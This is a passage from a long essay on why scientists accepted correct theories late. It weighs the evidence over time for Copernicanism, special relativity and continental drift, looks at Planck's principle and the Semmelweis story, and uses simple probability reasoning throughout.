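| Mars | 0.658 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 0.192 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Saturn | 0.108 | 9.2 | 9.5 |

Gingerich found that the errors in published predictions were about as large after Copernicus as before. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* disputes this, using Tycho's notebook comparisons of his own observations with Ptolemy's and Copernicus's tables. Of 301 comparisons of position along the zodiac, Copernicus's tables were closer in 172 and Ptolemy's in 122. Copernicus's were much better for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and Ptolemy's for the Sun and Venus. For distance above or below the zodiac's midline, Ptolemy's tables were closer in 118 of 198 comparisons. In total, Copernicus's tables were closer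 in 248 comparisons and Ptolemy's in 240.

Counting how often each set of tables was more accurate understates Copernicus's advantage, because Ptolemy's wins were often tiny. In predicting Saturn's position along the zodiac, Copernicus typically won by about two degrees and Ptolemy by about a twentieth of a degree. But in August 1593 both sets of tables misplaced Mars by more than four degrees, over eight times the Moon's apparent width. Gingerich notes that this error recurred for a few weeks every 32 years, and that apparently nobody had noticed it for centuries.

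*Inference* goes too far in concluding that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory. Copernicus's tables used more recent observations than the medieval tables did, and newer data can improve predictions whether the Earth or the Sun is placed at the centre. The person who made all these comparisons also never believed that the Earth moves.

### What an astronomer of 1600 could believe

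Tycho had kept what was good in Copernicus's system without moving the Earth. In the system he published in 1588, the planets circle the Sun, and the Sun carries them along as it circles a motionless Earth. The distances between the Sun, the Earth and the planets are always the same as in Copernicus's system. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by observing where a planet appears, so every such observation had a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the opening section.

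In 1600, the differences between Tycho's system and Copernicus's mostly favoured Tycho. His system predicted no yearly shift in the stars, and astronomers saw none. It allowed stars of plausible size. It also left the Earth at rest, and no physics of the time could explain how something so heavy could move round the Sun without anyone feeling it. Tycho argued that on a spinning Earth a cannonball fired eastward should fly farther than one fired westward. Fully answering him required an idea that physicists did not yet have, that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it.

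In *The case of early Copernicanism*, Crupi (2023) disputes the conclusion of many philosophers and historians that the early Copernicans were right by luck. For Crupi, a fact strongly supports a theory when the theory's core ideas let you derive that fact from another, independent one. Astronomers sometimes see Mars ninety degrees away from the Sun, which in Copernicus's system is possible only if its orbit lies outside the Earth's. The Earth must then overtake Mars when Mars is opposite the Sun, so Mars should appear to move backwards at that time, and it always does. In Ptolemy's system this is true only because someone timed the epicycle to match. Crupi lists nine facts of this kind.

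The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius objected that the success of Copernicus's theory proved little, since true conclusions can follow from false premises. Kepler replied in 1596 that a Copernican can infer one phenomenon from another, which a merely clever arrangement of circles doesn't allow.

The nine facts are good evidence against Ptolemy but much weaker evidence that the Earth moves. Crupi gets the stronger result by treating Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's, with only the core claim that the planets go round the Earth in a few combined circles. If the core claim of Tycho's system is instead that the planets circle the Sun, all nine facts follow from it just as they do from Copernicus's. Crupi regards the choice between these descriptions as a matter of wording, but the case for Copernicus over Tycho depends on it.

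Crupi admits that ancient astronomers already knew many of the facts in question, so if those facts pointed so clearly to a moving Earth, it is odd that Aristarchus won so little support. Gingerich similarly sees no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended the Sun-centred system centuries before Copernicus.

Danielson and Graney say that by 1600 no more than a dozen serious astronomers had stopped believing that the Earth was motionless. Tredwell and Barker describe many more who used Copernicus's methods to calculate positions while rejecting the Earth's motion or saying nothing about it. This was sensible, because an informed astronomer could reasonably think that Ptolemy was probably wrong about the planets, that Tycho's arrangement was the safest one to accept, and that Copernicus's was well worth pursuing. Kepler and Galileo went further and believed Copernicus's arrangement,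 which was a bigger risk than the evidence required, though hardly a foolish one.

Tycho's caution came from scripture as well as evidence, and he quarrelled with Rothmann about whether the Bible's authors had merely adapted their words to ordinary people. Blair notes that Tycho had rejected the moving Earth by 1574, well before he began checking Copernicus's numbers, so the star-size argument, though a good one, can't have been what first persuaded him.

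### What had changed by 1650

Galileo's telescope observations ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho's. In 1610 he saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which can happen only if Venus circles the Sun, as it does in Tycho's system. Jupiter's moons showed that not everything goes round the Earth, but Tycho had never claimed that everything did.

In 1651 Riccioli published a survey of the arguments about whether the Earth moves. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) goes through his list of 49 arguments for Copernicus and 77 against. He considered the size of the stars the strongest argument against. Another concerned falling bodies. Riccioli realised that on a spinning Earth the top of a tower moves eastward slightly faster than its base, so a dropped ball should land a little to the east, and nobody had seen this happen. The effect is real,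 but from a tower 100 metres high at the latitude of Bologna, where Riccioli worked, the ball lands only about 1.6 centimetres off, and a breeze or a shaky hand can easily hide that. Nobody convincingly detected the deflection until Ferdinand Reich did in the 1830s.

Danielson and Graney conclude that opponents of Copernicus still had respectable science on their side at this point. They are right about the stars, but they give little weight to Kepler. His tables of 1627, based on ellipses, predicted the planets far better than any earlier ones. A follower of Tycho could copy the ellipses by letting the Sun carry them round the Earth. Kepler's third law, T² = a³, which relates a planet's period to its distance from the Sun, was harder to copy. The Earth, with a period of one year at a distance of 1, fits the law exactly, as it must if it is a planet. In Tycho's system this fit is a coincidence,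 because the Sun goes round the Earth and the law describes orbits round the Sun.

An informed astronomer of 1650 had no good reason to believe Ptolemy's system, but could reasonably choose either Copernicus's or Tycho Brahe's. Copernicus's system, as improved by Kepler, was gaining support, but anyone who accepted it also had to accept that the stars were enormous. Published opinions are an imperfect guide to what people thought, because the Catholic Church had suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 and condemned Galileo in 1633. Riccioli, who argued against Copernicus, was a Jesuit priest, so he could not have published the opposite conclusion even if he had reached it.

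The forum essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* says that most of us would not have accepted the Sun-centred system on the evidence of the time. That is probably right for 1600. For 1650, it depends on whether a person found the coincidences in Earth-centred systems harder to accept than the giant stars that the Sun-centred system seemed to require.

Many scientists accepted that the Earth moves before anyone had observed the shift in the stars that this motion should cause. Robert Hooke admitted in 1674 that nobody had yet found certain proof either way, though by then, according to Danielson and Graney, a growing majority of scientists accepted Copernicus. Newton's *Principia* followed in 1687. Nielsen told Patel that he finds Newton's theory compelling partly because the same law explained the planets, falling objects and the tides. The theory was also incompatible with Tycho's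 system, in which the massive Sun circles the much lighter Earth.

### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium filling all of space, which they called the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take longer to travel a certain distance and back along the direction of motion than across it. For an arm of length L, with light moving at speed c and the Earth at speed v, the two times are

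along: (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)

across: (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The Earth moves round the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If light travelled through a stationary ether, its round-trip times along two equal, perpendicular paths should therefore differ by about five parts in a billion. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested this by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along perpendicular arms and recombining them to produce a pattern of bright and dark bands. Turning the apparatus should have moved the pattern by 0.4 of a band, but they saw less than a twentieth of that shift.

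The Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out only one kind of ether, a stationary one that has no effect on instruments moving through it, though popular accounts often say that it disproved the ether. Some physicists thought that the Earth might drag the nearby ether along with it. In the 1920s Dayton Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson, hoping that the drag would be weaker at high altitude. Michelson believed in the ether until he died in 1931.

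The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the stationary ether and supposed that motion through it shortens objects. If the interferometer arm that points along the motion shrinks by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), light takes the same time to travel out and back along both arms, and the effect vanishes. To make the rest of electromagnetism work, he introduced a "local time" for moving bodies, at first as a mathematical convenience. Henri Poincaré corrected and extended the scheme. Einstein's theory of 1905 contained the same equations, but he derived them from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. He needed no ether, because in his theory lengths and times depend on who measures them.

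Patel suggested to Nielsen that no experiment could distinguish Lorentz's interpretation from Einstein's. Nielsen thought that was too strong and pointed to later tests of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. The best-known test uses muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere. A muon lasts 2.2 microseconds on average, so at nearly the speed of light it would travel about 660 metres if moving clocks did not slow down. Only about one muon in ten billion would then survive a 15-kilometre fall. According to relativity, a muon moving at 99.5% of the speed of light lasts ten times as long, so about one in ten should reach the ground. Bruno Rossi and David Hall counted muons at different altitudes in Colorado and reported in 1941 that faster muons decay more slowly, by the amount Einstein's equations give.

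Two earlier experiments had also tested whether moving clocks slow down. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported a version of Michelson and Morley's experiment with arms of unequal length. If motion only shortened objects, the interference pattern should have drifted as the Earth's speed changed over the day and the year. It didn't, which makes sense if motion also slows clocks. In 1938 Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell detected the slowing in light from fast-moving hydrogen. Ives, who rejected relativity, took the result as support for Lorentz's theory.

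Patel's claim was close to the truth. In the finished version of Lorentz's theory, moving clocks really do slow down, because motion through the ether alters the forces inside them. Nielsen's muons ruled out only an earlier version, in which local time was just a device for calculation. The muons still count a little in Einstein's favour. Lorentz had worked out his theory for electrical forces, but muons decay through a different force that nobody knew about in 1904. He would have had to add the assumption that this force changes with motion in exactly the same way. Einstein needed no such assumption, because his principles apply to every force, known or unknown.

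Most physicists accepted special relativity before any of these tests. Max Planck took it up almost at once, Hermann Minkowski recast it in 1908 as a geometry of space and time, and by about 1911 many German physicists had accepted it. The evidence was mixed at the time. Walter Kaufmann's 1906 measurements of fast electrons seemed to contradict both Lorentz and Einstein, and later work in their favour took years to become convincing.

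The historian Brush has examined why physicists accepted relativity. Possible reasons include its successful predictions, its mathematical appeal and Michelson and Morley's 1887 result. That result cannot explain why physicists preferred Einstein's theory to Lorentz's, since both accounted for it. Lorentz's theory made the ether undetectable, but it needed several separate effects that happened to hide the ether perfectly. Einstein explained in one step why there was nothing to detect. His theory was also more useful because it led him to general relativity, which few physicists could ignore after the eclipse of 1919.

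### Acceptance before the decisive test

Scientists accepted both the Earth's motion and Einstein's account of time before anyone made the measurements that are supposed to have confirmed them. Most astronomers believed that the Earth moves long before Bessel measured a parallax, and probably before Bradley discovered the aberration of starlight. Many physicists had accepted Einstein's account of time decades before anyone tested it by counting muons. If scientists always waited for a decisive test, they would accept correct theories much later than they do. The difficulty of testing a theory can explain why scientists doubted it at first, but not why they stopped doubting it when they did.

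Scientists can take a long time to accept a correct theory partly because a test can provide evidence without being decisive. A theory that explains several coincidences at once deserves a higher probability than one that has to explain each separately, because the coincidences would be unlikely if the theory were false. But scientists can disagree about how unlikely, so they will accept it at different times. Nielsen observed that Lorentz, Poincaré and Michelson, three of the best physicists alive at the time, never accepted special relativity, and that science has no standard procedure for settling such disagreements.

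Preferring tidy explanations is also risky. Kepler found his nested-solids model at least as beautiful as anything in Copernicus, but it was wrong. Brush (2010) points out in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that a theory is right either, because another hypothesis might have predicted the same thing.

When two theories predict the same results, choosing the wrong one does little immediate harm, so scientists can reasonably accept one without a decisive test. Sailors and almanac makers could have used Kepler's tables whether or not the Earth moved, and an engineer gets the same numbers from Lorentz's theory as from Einstein's. The choice matters more for what research scientists try next. A physicist who thought the Sun circled the Earth would have had trouble arriving at Newton's law of gravity, and one who thought the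 ether was real would have had less reason to look for gravity in the shape of space and time.

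## Continental drift as a test case

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Most geologists had rejected the idea by the 1930s, but nearly all accepted a version of it by 1970. Popular accounts often use the story to show how stubborn scientists are, but Trefil argues that they were sensibly waiting for data.

### What Wegener got right and wrong

Wegener argued that all the land on Earth had once formed a single continent, Pangaea, which broke up into pieces that drifted apart. The idea was old. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, lists more than a dozen people who had suggested something like it, going back to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596. Wegener had much more evidence than they did, and he presented it in four editions of a book between 1915 and 1929. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*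 (2026) describes the main points:

- The coasts of Africa and South America fit together.
- Rock formations on one side of the Atlantic continue on the other. The Cape Fold Belt in South Africa, for example, lines up with the Sierra de la Ventana in Argentina.
- The same fossil plants and animals occur on continents thousands of kilometres apart.
- Some rocks record climates that don't suit their present latitude. Fossil corals, for instance, occur in parts of Europe and North America that are now too cold for coral.

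The most striking climate evidence came from ancient glaciers, which covered parts of South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica around 300 million years ago. Glaciers scratch the rock beneath them, and the palaeontologist Gould explains in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that the scratches in eastern South America show ice arriving from what is now open ocean. In India the ice seems to have come from what is now a tropical sea, while Canada and Siberia had none. These patterns make sense if the southern continents were joined near the South Pole.

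Wegener was much less reliable on speeds and forces. He cited measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe at ten metres a year. Continents move 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, so his figure was at least 200 times too high, and Trefil notes that the measurement error was larger than the supposed movement. Wegener found such speeds plausible because he thought Greenland and Europe had separated during the recent ice ages. They separated about 55 million years ago. An international programme measured longitudes from 1925 to 1933 and found no movement. At two centimetres a year, the Atlantic would have widened by only 16 centimetres over those eight years, far too little for the instruments to detect. Tycho Brahe had similarly failed to find the parallax of Mars because it was too small for his instruments.

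Wegener also thought that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents through the ocean floor. He relied on an early report that the rock beneath the oceans melts at a lower temperature than continental rock and so would give way, but it actually melts at a higher temperature. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak.

*Not Getting the Drift* (Krill 2009) reprints summaries of the papers from a 1926 symposium on continental drift held by American petroleum geologists. Some of the objections were good. Chester Longwell of Yale said that Wegener's account of a weak ocean floor ignored the structure of mountains. Wegener believed that mountains formed when the floor resisted an advancing continent, but a floor weak enough for a continent to plough through could hardly have resisted it. Longwell's colleague Charles Schuchert found that joining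 Brazil to Africa and Newfoundland to Ireland left Central America 1,200 miles from South America. He also calculated that the two sides of the Atlantic shared no more than 5% of their fossil species, though they should have shared 50–75% if they had been a single continent.

Schuchert's test of the fit was weaker than it looked. The real edge of a continent is the underwater slope where the seabed drops away, and Wegener had said that the fit should be made there. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey did this carefully in 1958 and found that Africa and South America matched very well. Jeffreys still wrote in 1964, "I simply deny there is an agreement." In 1965, Edward Bullard's group at Cambridge calculated the fit and also found a very good match.

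### Sunken land bridges

Geologists who believed in fixed continents also had to explain the fossils. They usually proposed that animals and plants had crossed the oceans on land that later sank. This conflicted with isostasy, the principle that the Earth's crust floats on denser rock below. Continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor, so a continent can't sink into it, just as a plank can't sink into water.

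In the early 1930s Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford tried to reduce the difficulty by making the bridges narrow, like the isthmus of Panama. Their bridges ran from Brazil to West Africa, from Africa to India by way of Madagascar, and from Asia through Australia and Antarctica to South America. Willis also used them to explain the ice. He argued that they would have cut off a cold southern ocean, which could freeze at its edges and send glaciers into South America. To explain the ice in India, 3,000 miles farther north, he proposed that the ground there had been very high.

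The historian Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift* that the only evidence for these links was the fossils they were supposed to explain. The links didn't explain the fossils very well, either. Works in Progress notes that a species able to cross several thousand miles through changing climates should also have spread widely within each continent.

American geologists widely accepted the land links anyway, and caution does not explain why. Anyone who wanted strong evidence for drift should have wanted it for the links too, and would have left the question open. Gould says that to any right-thinking geologist of the 1930s, drift seemed ten times as absurd as imaginary land bridges thousands of miles long.

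### The evidence from the seafloor

The first important new evidence came from rocks on land. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which shows how far the rock was from the magnetic pole at the time. In the 1950s British physicists found that rocks of different ages on one continent pointed to different positions of the pole, so either the pole or the continent had moved. They then found that rocks from different continents gave different paths for the pole. Since there is only one north magnetic pole, the continents must have moved relative to one another.

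In *The Continental Drift Controversy*, the philosopher and historian Frankel considers this work badly underrated. He says most opponents of drift took little notice of it. Some didn't understand it, some hadn't read the main papers, and some rejected it on hearsay.

Meanwhile the US Navy wanted magnetic maps of the seabed to help submarines navigate, and provided nearly 90% of the money for academic oceanography in the 1950s. Surveyors off the west coast of North America found long parallel stripes of rock, magnetised in alternating directions. Around 1960 the geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new seafloor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined this with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. New rock takes on the direction of the field as it cools, so a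 spreading seafloor should carry a stripe for each period between reversals. Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but journals rejected it.

Their hypothesis makes a precise prediction:

distance of a stripe's edge from the ridge = spreading speed × time since that reversal

The Earth's magnetic field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from the ridge at one centimetre a year on each side, the edge of the first magnetic stripe should be 7.8 kilometres from the ridge. Geologists had dated earlier reversals from lava on land, so a single speed for each ridge had to give the right distance for every edge. By 1966 it did, and clay cores from the deep sea showed the same sequence of reversals. If the continents were fixed, there was no reason to expect the distances to fit, so the likelihood ratio in favour of drift was very large.

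Opinion then changed quickly. Maurice Ewing, whose Arctic theory of the ice ages had failed, led a group at the Lamont observatory that had called the magnetic evidence unreliable but changed its mind in 1966 and 1967. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* quotes an April 1967 report that geologists were still divided over whether the evidence was proof. By 1970 they had almost all accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates that carry the continents. They did not revive Wegener's idea that the continents plough through the ocean floor. Astronomers did not measure the movement directly until the 1980s, so in this case too, acceptance came before the most direct test.

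Opinion on drift changed faster than it should have if stubbornness had been the main obstacle. Gould remembers a professor who mocked a visiting Australian supporter of drift and two years later was happily redoing his life's work. Krill found the opposite pattern in print. Of more than 60 opponents of drift on his list, only one, Amadeus Grabau, later published in favour of it. But the list includes a publication from 1950 or later for only 11 of its 65 names. Most of the others had no chance to be persuaded by the seafloor evidence, and Ewing, who was persuaded, isn't on the list.

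### The missing mechanism

The most common explanation for the delay is that nobody knew what could move a continent. Gould accepts it, but Oreskes calls it false. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and that these currents carry the continents around five centimetres a year. This is close to the modern account. According to Oreskes, many geologists read Holmes's papers and thought he had found the cause, but opposition to drift continued.

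Frankel adds that geologists accepted plate tectonics almost at once, even though it only described how the plates move and didn't explain the forces that move them. Trefil says plate tectonics did supply a mechanism, but its founders were clear that it didn't. Frankel concludes that the lack of a mechanism was never a good reason to reject drift.

Jeffreys had argued from earthquake waves that the rock below the crust was too stiff to let continents move, and a theory that seems to conflict with physics deserves a lower starting probability. His objection could reasonably count against drift in 1930 and still be outweighed by the much stronger evidence available in 1966. Scientists accepted drift before they had a full mechanism for it, as they did with the orbital theory of the ice ages.

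Holmes didn't fully accept drift either, though he pursued the theory. In his 1944 textbook he wrote that speculative ideas of this kind had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them, and in 1953 he admitted to "a nagging prejudice against continental drift".

### How good was the early evidence?

Gould argues that the evidence from rocks on the continents was "every bit as good" when geologists rejected drift as it was after they accepted it. They had explained it away because their theory ruled out drift, and they took it as proof once a new theory required drift. One of his two examples, fossil trilobites, supports this less well. Trilobites were sea animals, and their fossils fall into two groups whose locations don't match the present shores of the Atlantic. Gould's explanation is that Europe and North America were apart, then joined, and then split again along a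 slightly different line. Wegener's theory included only the final split. Krill notes that the Dutch geologist Willem van der Gracht described an earlier Atlantic in 1928, but few geologists took up the idea.

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, tried to calculate how probable drift should have seemed. They gave it a starting probability of 0.05 and then estimated how likely each kind of evidence was if drift was true and if it was false:

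| Evidence | If drift is true | If drift is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct sign of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 81, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift in the 1930s was not rational, and that pursuing it was at least rational.

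Their result depends heavily on the three values of 0.1, which they chose knowing that drift is true. If each were 0.2, the final probability would be 0.35, and if each were 0.3, it would be 0.14. A geologist who took land bridges seriously would have chosen a higher value for the fossils. The calculation also treats the kinds of evidence as independent, but geologists inferred ancient climates partly from fossils, so it counts some evidence twice. It supports pursuing drift, which was sensible at any of these probabilities, much more strongly than accepting it.

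### Why Americans objected more than South Africans

Geologists in South Africa, India and South America were fairly receptive to Wegener's theory, while most in North America and the Soviet Union were hostile. In Germany, according to *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007), reactions ranged from eager acceptance to violent rejection by prominent scientists whose own theories were under attack.

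Oreskes argues that American geologists were hostile to drift because of beliefs they already held. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, whereas Wegener seemed to start with one and look for support. They also believed in uniformitarianism, the principle of interpreting the past by what happens today. Geologists used fossils to locate ancient climate zones, a method that would be much less reliable if the continents had moved.

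The third commitment was to a particular version of isostasy. The English mathematician John Henry Pratt had suggested that mountains float high because their rock is lighter, while the astronomer George Airy had suggested that their crust is thicker. American surveyors used Pratt's version to predict the pull of gravity across the United States very accurately. Drifting continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, as in Airy's version, so the Americans kept Pratt's and rejected drift. Fano and Macchia point out that this was a mistake in logic, because the success of Pratt's version didn't show that Airy's was wrong.

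Some facts fit the claim about method badly. The British geologist Philip Lake complained in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (quoted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*), so the complaint wasn't peculiar to Americans. Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had named the method of multiple hypotheses, listed eighteen objections to drift, but the philosopher Ronald Giere (cited by Fano and Macchia) thinks Chamberlin was more interested in defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than his father's method. American geologists also accepted the isthmian links, which broke their own rules at least as badly as drift did. Elizabeth Van Nostrand reports in a forum note that Oreskes's sources, when checked, do not support the claim about differences in method, but she gives no examples, so her report adds little to the other evidence.

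Frankel instead found that geologists' opinions of drift depended strongly on where they worked and what they studied. Those who studied the ancient southern glaciers favoured it, while those who worked in regions whose geology seemed to make sense on its own, such as North America, saw no need for it. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says that drift answered questions no American was asking. Van Nostrand finds this explanation much more plausible than Oreskes's, though less well proven than Frankel implies, and notes that drift gained early support in most of the southern lands that had once been joined.

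Americans who went to Antarctica provide the best test. William Long and Warren Hamilton learned geology in North America, and both came to support drift after working on Antarctic rocks. If American ideas about method had been the main obstacle, working on different rocks should have made little difference. But people who were already open to drift may have been more willing to go. Frankel's explanation fits Australia less well, which has the traces of ancient ice and was once joined to Antarctica, but where most geologists believed in fixed continents until the 1960s.

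### Reading about rocks and seeing them

Geologists in Johannesburg and New Haven could read the same papers but had reason to trust them differently. Works in Progress explains that two geologists could visit the same site and return with very different notes, so most relied on rocks they knew or colleagues they trusted.

Suppose a geologist sees the matching rocks on both continents and gives them a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the table. Another only reads about them, and thinks there is a one in four chance that an enthusiast for drift would have reported a match whatever the rocks looked like. The probability of such a report is then

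if drift is true: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.925

if drift is false: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.325

The ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8. If the reader has the same doubt about the climate and fossil evidence, the final probability of drift falls from 0.81 to 0.12. One geologist can therefore reasonably accept drift while the other reasonably rejects it.

Americans also had evidence near home that seemed to contradict Wegener. Rock near Boston looked like a glacial deposit from the time when, according to him, the area lay on the equator. Wegener replied that the rock might not be glacial, or might date from a different time. The rock later proved to be hundreds of millions of years older than geologists had thought, but in the 1920s his reply must have sounded like an excuse.

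Distrusting reports was reasonable only if people were willing to go and look, and some were. The Carnegie Institution, an American foundation, paid for the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to visit South America in 1923 to check Wegener's matches. He found many more, but his work made little impression in North America.

### Textbooks and editors

Krill blames a few powerful people, above all Schuchert, who edited the *American Journal of Science* and wrote the leading American textbook on the Earth's history. In 1927 Holmes offered the journal a paper on his circulating currents, but Schuchert answered, "I will not ask you to write the paper". Krill also says that Schuchert removed arrows from a textbook map because they showed the ancient ice flowing in directions that supported drift. Schuchert's younger colleagues Longwell and Carl Dunbar carried on the textbooks, from which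 generations of students learned that the continents were fixed.

Krill calls this a concerted effort to block the theory, and admits that he was looking for cover-ups. He had seen only the parts of Schuchert's letters that Oreskes had published. Other evidence suggests that supporters could still present their case. Van der Gracht, who organised the 1926 symposium and favoured drift, wrote 105 of the 226 pages of its proceedings. Holmes published elsewhere. Krill thinks few Americans saw his papers, but Oreskes says they were widely read. Yale's textbooks also could not have turned Australian or Soviet geologists against drift.

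If Krill is right about the map, Schuchert not only doubted drift but also kept students from seeing which way the ice flowed. He could have shown them and still said that drift was probably wrong. Theory risk doesn't explain that, or the ridicule of Wegener. According to Discover's *Continental Drift*, experts diagnosed him with "moving crust disease and wandering pole plague".

Prejudice probably delayed the acceptance of continental drift less than the difficulty of testing it did. No geologist in 1930 could have found the decisive evidence, the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, because detecting them took sensitive magnetic instruments towed by ships, which engineers developed to hunt submarines in the Second World War. But magnetic evidence from land was in print by the late 1950s, and many geologists who could have read it didn't, so neglect explains perhaps the last ten years of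 the delay better than caution does.

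## Whether stubbornness delays acceptance

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who had attacked Wegener's mechanism, never accepted that continents move. He died in 1989, two decades after his field had adopted plate tectonics. The physicist Max Planck thought such people were typical. He wrote in his autobiography that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents," but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People now call this Planck's principle. If it is true, theory risk explains very little, because a field accepts a correct theory only when enough of its opponents are gone, however strong the evidence.

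### The case for stubbornness

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made Planck's remark famous by quoting it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions, and that they resist attempts to replace it. Someone who has spent a career in one paradigm has a lot to lose. The mathematician Steve Smale suggests a less selfish reason in his slides *obstructions to new ideas*. He hypothesizes that a scientist's picture of the field matures by about age thirty, much as a first language does, and that later ideas fall outside it almost by definition.

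In a 1961 survey of the subject in *Science*, the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had written a great deal about how religion and ideology obstruct discoveries but very little about how scientists do. Some of the causes he listed would also sway a careful person, such as a conflict between the discovery and a well-supported theory. Others have little to do with evidence, such as scientists' religious beliefs, older scientists' resistance to younger ones, and the discoverer being unknown, coming from another speciality or belonging to a rival school.

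In one of Barber's examples, the British Association for the Advancement of Science received a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh, but his name had somehow gone missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. This reversal was partly a judgement about base rates, not just snobbery. Rayleigh's papers were right far more often than strangers' papers, so his name was evidence of the paper's merit, though weaker evidence than a careful reading. Barber warned that cases of resistance don't prove that scientists resist more than they accept, or that they are less open-minded than other people.

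Popular accounts are less careful. The online essay *Science advances one funeral at a time* lists eight pioneers whom their colleagues dismissed, including Wegener and these four:

- Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands
- Barbara McClintock, who discovered that genes can move between chromosomes
- Barry Marshall, who drank a culture of bacteria to show that they cause stomach disease
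- Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals, solids whose atoms are ordered but never repeat regularly

These stories challenge the argument about caution, because a scientist who is only being cautious has no reason to mock a colleague or throw him out of a research group, as happened to Shechtman.

### Semmelweis and his critics

Xconomy (2015) gives the usual account of Semmelweis, a Hungarian obstetrician at the Vienna General Hospital who worked out that doctors were spreading childbed fever, an often fatal infection, among new mothers. He made the doctors wash in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell by 90%. His colleagues scorned him, mostly because they thought that gentlemen like themselves could not be unclean.

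The figure for deaths is about right. The hospital had one maternity clinic staffed by doctors and students, who also dissected corpses, and another staffed by midwives, who didn't. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 2.8% in the midwives'. Semmelweis introduced handwashing in May 1847, and in 1848 the rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

The rest of the story needs correcting. The line about gentlemen having clean hands usually traces back to the American Charles Meigs, who was arguing against the Boston doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes. Several of the most respected doctors in Vienna supported Semmelweis, including Ferdinand Hebra, Josef Škoda and Carl Rokitansky. Gustav Michaelis introduced chlorine washing in Kiel. Semmelweis lost his post in Vienna in 1849, partly because of hospital politics after the revolution of 1848, but became a professor in Pest in 1855.

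Semmelweis's critics also had decent arguments, and he made his theory easier to dispute by publishing no full account until his book of 1861. For years most doctors knew it only from short notices in which his friends attributed childbed fever to matter from corpses. Doctors elsewhere could reply that the disease also occurred in hospitals where nobody dissected. Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, doubted that enough matter could lodge under a student's fingernails to kill a patient. The disease also came and went in waves, so a few good months proved little, although by the end of 1848 the rate had stayed low too long for that objection to hold.

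The theory in the book was wrong in an important way. K. Codell Carter, who translated it, stresses that Semmelweis blamed every case on decaying animal matter, at a time when doctors thought most diseases had many causes. Carl Braun, his successor in Vienna, listed thirty causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses twenty-eighth. The usual cause is a bacterium that healthy people can carry in their throats, so a doctor with clean hands could still infect a patient, and critics who reported exceptions may well have been right. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki concludes that Semmelweis reasoned much less well than his admirers suppose. The surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland puts much of the blame for the theory's slow acceptance on Semmelweis's failure to publish and his abuse of opponents, some of whom he called murderers in open letters.

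All this justifies doubting the theory, but it doesn't justify refusing to wash. Washing took a few minutes and made hands sore, while the possible gain was about ten lives for every hundred mothers. Even if someone valued those lives at only a thousand times the nuisance, the adoption rule, L ÷ (G + L), gives a probability threshold of 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. A doctor who thought Semmelweis was almost certainly wrong should still have washed, since people can use an idea without accepting it.

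### How many of the stories hold up

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist whose post about choline appeared earlier, took a popular list of scientists whom the establishment had supposedly ridiculed and checked the first ten. The result, in Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), was that about a third fitted the pattern:

| Scientist | Idea | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hannes Alfvén | Electrically charged gas matters as much as gravity in space | Fits |
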